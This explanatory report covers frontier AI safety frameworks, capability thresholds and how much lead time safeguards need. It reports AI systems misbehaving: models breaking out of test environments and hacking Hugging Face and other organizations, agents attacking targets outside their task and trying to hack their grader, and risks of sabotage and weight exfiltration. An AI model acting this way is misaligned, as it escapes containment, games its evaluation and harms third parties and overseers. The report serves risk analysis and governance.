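# Hardening AI safety and security before each new capability level, and whether capability-gated deployment can keep pace

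## Background: how frontier models are built, released and graded by risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, expect some of them to become dangerous in partly foreseeable ways. For example, a model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone else make a pathogen. Since 2023, several developers have published policies, called safety frameworks, that link a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it must have. Their central practice is capability-gated deployment, in which the developer further trains, uses or releases a model only when the protections set for its capability level are in place.

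Hardening safety and security before each new capability level is hard to do on time because protections take time to build while models keep improving. Knowing how developers build a model, and at which points it can first do damage, helps explain the difficulty.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of overlapping stages. A developer first gathers and cleans huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (layers of connected processing units) works through billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The resulting strengths are numbers called the model weights. For practical purposes they are the model, so anyone with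 a copy and enough hardware can run it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they are useful, even before the model is released, and a thief can run them without the developer's protections. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company cannot undo training the way it can end a model's use. If the company withdraws a model from the public or tells its staff to stop using it, the risks from that use end, but the stored weights remain worth stealing even if nobody trains the model further.

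Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or a program may check them, as with mathematical answers or code. Bengio and colleagues report that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers also surround models with software that lets them browse the web, operate a computer and pursue a goal over many steps; a model set up this way is called an AI agent. Because a model's abilities can change after pre-training, it may pass a dangerous level during reinforcement learning, or after release, when its developer updates it or gives it new tools.

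Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. A model that can run code and reach networks can harm third parties through its own actions even at this stage. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that Anthropic's Claude models broke out of their test environments and entered three outside organizations.

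Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without public release. In January 2025, METR described two further ways it can cause harm. Employees may misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and an agent with unintended goals may sabotage the research it is supposed to assist or try to copy its own weights to outside machines.

External release comes last, and it is the point at which customers can begin to misuse the model. A developer can keep the weights and give customers access through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". While the developer runs the model on its own machines, it can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. It gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights.

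METR argues that frontier models are more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology than like cars. Car makers run crash tests before sale because a car's main risk falls on its users and those around them once it is on the road. For pathogens and nuclear technology, governments demand strong security long before anyone uses them. METR says a test just before public release is still necessary but does not address theft, internal misuse or a model's behavior during training. The incidents of 2026 support that argument, at least for the model's own actions.

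### The three dangers that most thresholds concern

Safety frameworks concentrate on rare and very large harms, and leave most of the harms that people associate with AI to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it could plausibly cause severe harm and the relevant ability can be measured. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

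METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks and finds that most cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The worry about biological weapons, which many developers extend to chemical ones, is that a model might supply expertise an attacker lacks. Much of the relevant information is already public, but most people lack the skill to plan the work, carry out laboratory procedures and find out why an experiment failed. A patient, knowledgeable assistant could provide some of that skill. Researchers call this extra help "uplift" and try to measure it against what the same person could do without the model. In early 2025 OpenAI judged that deep research, its web research agent, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats when run without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report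 that later that year several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help, even though the tests had not demonstrated it.

The evidence is more direct in cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's graded comparison of nine developers, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, so training it out of a model would also harm security. OpenAI also warns that a model skilled enough to get around the company's monitoring and sandboxes (sealed environments for running code) could weaken the company's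 ability to track and contain every other risk.

Automated AI research could be dangerous even if it injures no one directly. METR describes the danger as models that speed up AI development by doing research at the level of a human expert. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could then appear too quickly for its oversight to identify and contain them. This acceleration matters more for capability-gated deployment than any other risk on the list, because it would also leave less time to prepare for biological and cyber threats. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but added that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently.

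Developers do not fully agree on these three. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation of people and models that resist human control, and Magic, a smaller developer, covers models that copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic's model supplies the clearest cyber example, but in older versions of its policy the company set no formal threshold for cyberattacks and only promised to keep assessing the ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the February 2026 rewrite removed even the references to cyber operations, without explanation.

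### What an if-then rule is

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe, whether the harm comes from misuse, theft or the model's own actions. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens and a lock on the server that holds the model's weights.

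An if-then rule connects a threshold to safeguards. In rough terms, one rule in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is that if a model can give a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not release it until its safeguards against misuse and its security controls meet a set standard. To apply the rule, OpenAI tests the model and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, OpenAI checks the safeguards before release.

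A developer can require safeguards before it releases a model. For the ability in this example, OpenAI requires security controls during development, since someone could steal the model before launch. For a higher level of danger, which it calls Critical, it requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and its stated rule was to halt further development until it had.

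The rule is tied to ability because ability is what makes a model dangerous, and size has become a poor guide to it. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. But ability is much harder to measure than the number of chips or weights, and a rule based on it can be no more reliable than the test used to measure it.

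OpenAI sets the threshold in its own rule, judges the results and decides whether the safeguards suffice, which affects how far an outsider can rely on the rule. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group.

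The rule also doesn't specify when work on the safeguards should begin, only what must happen once a model reaches the threshold. A developer could therefore follow it fully and still finish a model with no safeguards ready. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the same document. It wrote that the models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It added that more capable models would need safeguards it could rely on, and that designing them would take a new level of planning across the company.

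### How safety frameworks spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19 of that year. In it, Anthropic set out capability levels with matching protections and committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

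In the same month, governments and companies met in Seoul for the second in a series of international AI summits. Sixteen companies there signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish its own framework, and four more have joined since. The pledge was voluntary, but the number of frameworks rose quickly afterwards. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve.

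METR's December 2025 edition still listed twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund give the same total in March 2026. The companies' safety policies change often. Anthropic alone had issued eight versions by May 2026, and it dropped its promise to pause in the February 2026 rewrite.

Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions under which the company would hold back a release. A full gate needs both, and only eight of the frameworks have both.

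Some companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, had still not published a framework at the end of 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Five of the nine leading developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had a framework. The institute found none from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, all Chinese, and told Mistral, the leading European developer, to publish a full one.

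California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Testing models against thresholds set in advance also has support in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body with many Chinese members, recommends such tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its listed contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax.

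## Why safeguards should come first, and how much lead time that takes

If-then rules leave open when work on safeguards should begin. Some of the harms a frontier model could cause are irreversible, and they become possible once the model exists, even if no customer can use it yet. Safeguards against them take months to build and test, so a developer that wants them ready on time has to start while its models are still below the threshold. Developers can anticipate a threshold because capability has grown fairly steadily.

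### How well the premises hold

Only a few of AI's dangers involve irreversible harm. No one can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, or collect every copy of stolen model weights. The damage so far has been much milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), conceded in September that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can find and fix most of AI's everyday failures after release, so the argument for early hardening doesn't apply to them.

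Harm before a model goes on sale is better documented, since the break-outs of summer 2026 happened during testing. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities stops customers from misusing them, but it doesn't prevent theft or a break-out.

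Developers may also use a model for months before anyone outside can. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It identified three unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's staff were already using internal models to speed up their research, which is the danger that a threshold for automated AI research covers.

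Developers have published few figures on how long safeguards take. One dated example comes from Anthropic, which in November 2026 postponed pre-training its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve alignment and the protection of the weights. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in the months before, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and said it would wait longer if security still fell short in January.

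Six weeks measures how late the work was, not how long it takes, because the staff transfers began earlier and the company already had some protections. A lead time of 6 or 12 months for a whole set of safeguards is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one. AI may shorten it. Amodei credits Claude with speeding up work on the in-house software that is replacing outside components at Anthropic. Work that has to wait for people will speed up less. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, partly so that human researchers can study the new model first.

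Anthropic's experience in 2026 was a hard test of the premise that developers can see a threshold coming. The company's threshold for automated research is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, with a best guess of about twice as fast, which is almost exactly the threshold.

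Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the result surprised many specialists. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. An earlier warning came in May, when METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

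So developers can see the general direction well ahead, but can be off by months about when a model will cross a particular capability threshold. That weakens the premise, but it's also a reason to start earlier, because a developer that can't predict the date needs a larger safety margin.

### How fast capability grows

The best-known growth rates come from time horizons, a measure that Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) introduced. They timed human experts on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

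In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. It was 131 days for the period since 2023 and only 89 days for the period since 2024. The choice of tasks accounts for part of this speed. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

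The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has made similar estimates for hacking. It uses a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable over the years. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin. When AISI applied its 80% standard to METR's software tasks, the doubling time was about four months. That is probably the best single figure for planning, since two organizations using different tasks got estimates close to it.

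METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests the pace may still be rising. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

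The cause of the acceleration matters for planning. If AI's contribution to its own development is driving it, each stronger model may shorten the wait for the next, whereas growth driven by spending should slow when spending does. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

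### When the work has to start

Suppose that capability doubles every D months. Then D months before a model reaches a threshold, capability stands at half the threshold, and 2D months before, at a quarter. In general, L months before the crossing it stands at

1 / 2^(L/D) of the threshold.

If L is the lead time, work must start by this point. L must also include the interval between tests. A developer that tests its models every three months may discover up to three months late that they have passed the starting point, so if building and testing the safeguards takes nine months, L is 12 months.

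| Doubling time (D) | Start when L = 12 months | Start when L = 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1/3.3 of the threshold | 1/1.8 |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 1/2.8 |
| 89 days | 1/17 | 1/4.1 |

For example, if safeguards take 12 months to prepare and must be ready when models can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the starting point depends on how fast that task length grows. If it doubles every seven months, work has to start when models can do tasks of about 12 hours. If it doubles every four months, work has to start at five hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, at about two hours and 20 minutes. A developer that planned for seven-month doubling but faced 89-day doubling would have about five months to do 12 months of work.

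If progress accelerates during the lead time, the error grows, because doubling the pace squares the ratio. If the four-month trend doubled in pace, a developer with a 12-month lead time would have to begin at 1/64 of the threshold instead of 1/8. Starting that early, the developer would in effect have to work on safeguards all the time rather than prepare for a particular threshold.

### What the growth rates leave out

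The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6, was 2.86 doublings ahead of it, which would raise the time horizon about sevenfold, from about 12 hours to 87. This estimate deserves caution because it was converted from another capability index, not measured directly. If capability had been doubling every four months, a developer with a six-month lead time would have started work at 1/2.8 of the threshold, and after a jump of that size its next model would have been at more than twice the threshold. A 12-month lead time, with work starting at 1/8 of the threshold, would have been just enough. Capability can also jump between versions of one model. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that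 no model had finished before.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges this and adds that agents do much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Naam compares the benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

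If a gap of that kind stays constant, it does not change the starting point, because it shrinks the measured capability and the threshold by the same factor. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, practical research ability takes more than four months to double, and developers have more time than the table suggests. But his data cover only two companies and a few months, so they are weak grounds for choosing a smaller safety margin.

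The link between task length and danger is weaker still. AISI's hacking tasks are self-contained, and its simulated attacks run against small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. In biology, the length of the software tasks a model can complete doesn't show how much it would help a novice. AISI has measured that help directly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. A doubling time can't be calculated from a single comparison like this. The formula therefore fits automated research and hacking tolerably well, but a developer would need a series of such measurements before applying it to biological weapons.

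### The case against hardening early

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still object that early work may prepare for the wrong threat. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for and reduce them. He argues that laws written then might have created pointless work while missing the most important dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

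The same applies to safeguards. Anthropic's experience supports the objection, because the most striking danger of early 2026 was in cybersecurity, where the company had set no formal threshold. The objection also grows stronger as capabilities advance faster, because testing a model at 1/17 of a threshold may reveal very little about how one at the threshold will behave. But it applies mainly to protections designed for one danger, such as a filter for questions about pathogens. Secure storage for the weights and sealed test environments are useful whatever capabilities the model develops, so a developer can build those first and design the specific protections later.

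Another objection is that developers learn what safeguards must do by releasing models in steps. Many people using a modest model will find ways around its filters that no internal team would have thought of, and these do little harm while the model is weak. A developer that tries to perfect its protections in private loses this evidence, and may first face determined attackers when its model is already dangerous. Amodei makes a related point about the 2023 calls to slow AI down. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks extra time would have taught researchers almost nothing about controlling later models that can.

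This is a good argument for releasing weak models and learning from each, but a weaker one for waiting, since the lessons help only if the next step is small, and Mythos Preview may have been a sevenfold step. Some of the learning also doesn't depend on release. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei admits in his September essay that Anthropic traced its own break-outs partly to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments, which it could learn from tests alone.

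The most serious objection to putting safeguards first is that people lose AI's benefits while they wait. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is even partly right, a delay of months means that some people will die who could have been saved. Some of the lost benefits would also be protective. AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI this way. A developer that holds back such a model leaves those flaws unfixed, perhaps until a less careful competitor's model finds them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives this protective use as a reason for building AI at all, arguing that well-directed systems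 are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones.

Those losses come from delay, however, and a developer can avoid delay by starting on safeguards early enough to have them ready when the model is. Starting early does take engineers away from improving the model, but this is a much smaller loss than holding back a finished model. The objection is strongest when a developer starts late and must choose between withholding a useful model and releasing a poorly protected one.

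### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's September essay starts from the view that the industry is already in that position. Anthropic had long invested in reducing risk, he writes, but he had become convinced that this was no longer enough and that developers must also slow capability improvements so that risk prevention can keep up. He gives two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the Hugging Face attack, agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Because other companies, including Anthropic, had had milder incidents, he urges every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

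In terms of the formula, Amodei proposes changing D because it is too late to rely on L. If capability doubles every four months and models stand at 1/2.8 of a threshold, developers have six months left. If the safeguards take 12 months, developers can no longer start early enough, but stretching the doubling time to eight months would give them the time they need. Amodei does not ask them to halt training. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks the time would be worth having now, though it was not in 2023, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He also wants developers to use it for more careful operations, longer testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express'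 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one by itself, which is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In the other two, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and then governments worldwide would. Infobae objected that letting others check a company's work is not slowing down, and that the actual slowing depended on everyone else. Anthropic later decided to postpone pre-training, which partly answers this objection, though smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

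Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The METR findings add weight to that question, because Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate during the same weeks that Amodei called for a slower pace, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* points out. Amodei's reasoning may still be right despite a commercial motive, and the acceleration is evidence for his first concern. But his call alone is poor evidence that anyone will slow down.

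Zvi, a more cautious critic, disputes that extra time would be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small without explaining why he believes it, or how Anthropic would find out if it were false. The lead-time argument has the same gap because it treats L as a number of months. That is fair for locks, filters and monitoring, which engineers know roughly how to build. But nobody yet knows how long it would take to make a highly capable model reliably safe in its own actions, and without a value for L, developers can't calculate when to begin.

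## What the levels are and what each one requires

A developer needs to know both where the threshold lies and how long work on safeguards takes to calculate when to start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind define most of their thresholds in words rather than test scores. The companies differ in what they require at each threshold and at what stage those requirements apply.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

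OpenAI uses two levels for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or could operate laboratory equipment and produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

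For AI research, OpenAI sets High at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means that models can do all of the research themselves. OpenAI would recognize this either by a research agent better than any human scientist or by new generations of models taking a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its model o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks.

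OpenAI's requirements at High vary by risk area. It requires security controls during development for biology, cybersecurity and AI research. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity alone, the table of duties adds safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. For AI research, the table lists only security controls, although OpenAI describes High in that area as the milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work needed for Critical. This is a kind of lead-time rule, since it ties preparation for the higher threshold to reaching the lower one. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross any threshold, but gives no probability or number of months.

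If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out the necessary safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, it rated Astra Critical, still under the existing framework.

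OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026, but it has described new practices elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post of November 18, sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. The changes in the blog post are substantial, but neither document redefines High or Critical.

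### Critical in cybersecurity, term by term

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without ...", or if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish. Almost every term in this definition leaves it unclear whether some borderline models qualify.

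"Many" has no numerical definition. Suppose OpenAI tests a model on 20 well-defended systems and it breaks into three unrelated operating systems. That would alarm any security team, but few people would call three out of 20 "many". It's also unclear what counts as one system. If 12 products share code and a model exploits the same flaw in that code in all of them, that could count as 12 systems or one.

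OpenAI doesn't specify whether "hardened" means that the owner has installed every security update or that trained defenders are also watching the network. Its High level covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so part of the difference between High and Critical is the word "reasonably". A model that reliably breaks into up-to-date office networks with nobody on watch is High, but whether it is also Critical depends on how the reader interprets "hardened". "Critical systems" is ambiguous too. The phrase more often refers to power grids and hospitals, but it could include web browsers, which billions of people depend on.

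"Of all severity levels" could mean that the model must produce exploits of every grade, including those that give an attacker full control of a machine, or that exploits of any grade count. A model that finds hundreds of moderate flaws but no severe ones falls below the threshold on the first reading and could meet it on the second.

"Without human intervention" must allow some human involvement, because somebody has to start the program. It is unclear whether that person may also choose the target, restart a stuck run, or pick the one promising result out of a hundred. On a strict reading, a model is not Critical if it finds severe flaws in dozens of systems only after an expert has pointed to the suspicious file. But the expert's part may take minutes where the whole job once took weeks, so an attacker who has such an expert gains almost as much as from a fully independent model.

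The word "novel" in the description of attacks is a problem because it excludes a model that could take over a well-defended bank by combining familiar techniques without a mistake. The harm to the bank would be just as great as from a new strategy, but the model would be Critical only if it could also develop the zero-day exploits.

Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-day flaws in operating systems and browsers, so it probably meets the flaw-finding part of OpenAI's Critical threshold. It is unclear whether those systems count as hardened critical systems and whether the exploits covered every severity level. If OpenAI had built Mythos and classed it as Critical, its rules would have required it to halt development. Anthropic had no cyber threshold and so no comparable rule.

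OpenAI's decision on Astra suggests how it interprets its own wording. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This condition is easier to meet than "without human intervention", because a person could still guide some of the steps. The summary also omits severity levels and does not require the systems to be critical. It may be a loose paraphrase for the public. If it reflects the test OpenAI applied, the company resolved several of these ambiguities in favor of the stricter classification.

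### Anthropic's safety levels, and what replaced them

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied its capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale of protections modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. ASL-2 was the basic set of protections. ASL-3 added a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model weights. Anthropic had to move up a level when a model reached certain thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

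Developers defined the lower levels most clearly. Anthropic published a detailed plan for ASL-3 in October 2024, with layers of filters and monitoring and a long list of security controls. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above less defined until it could see how models developed. OpenAI's framework has the same weakness at its Critical level, so both developers had written the least about the protections that would probably take longest to build.

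Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the levels as the basis of the policy, though the ASL-3 protections remain. The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, consists mainly of a table that lists the capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what other companies do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't, arguing that a careful developer's pause achieves little if careless ones carry on.

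The difference is clearest in Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither using its products nor stealing its weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, so its plan and its recommendation are nearly the same for CB-1.

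CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Today the main obstacle to making one is a shortage of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for those experts, so that a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could design and deploy the weapon without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is what the team could do with the best AI models of 2023, a fixed date that keeps the threshold from rising each time a better model comes out.

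At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. But for the industry, it recommends protections that would stop even well-funded attackers. That would probably require security at about level 4 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale, which is meant to resist the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers. Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, anything less from Anthropic is presumably not enough.

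The other two thresholds concern the AI systems themselves. One covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. This threshold depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do, so a model can cross it without improving if staff give it more access.

A developer can meet the last threshold, which covers automated research, in two ways. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it each triple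 in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, which multiplies effective computing power by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Anthropic's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for pace. A company would meet Anthropic's by making two years of progress in one, while OpenAI's requires progress about five times as fast as in 2024. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but two equally advanced companies could honestly report opposite results.

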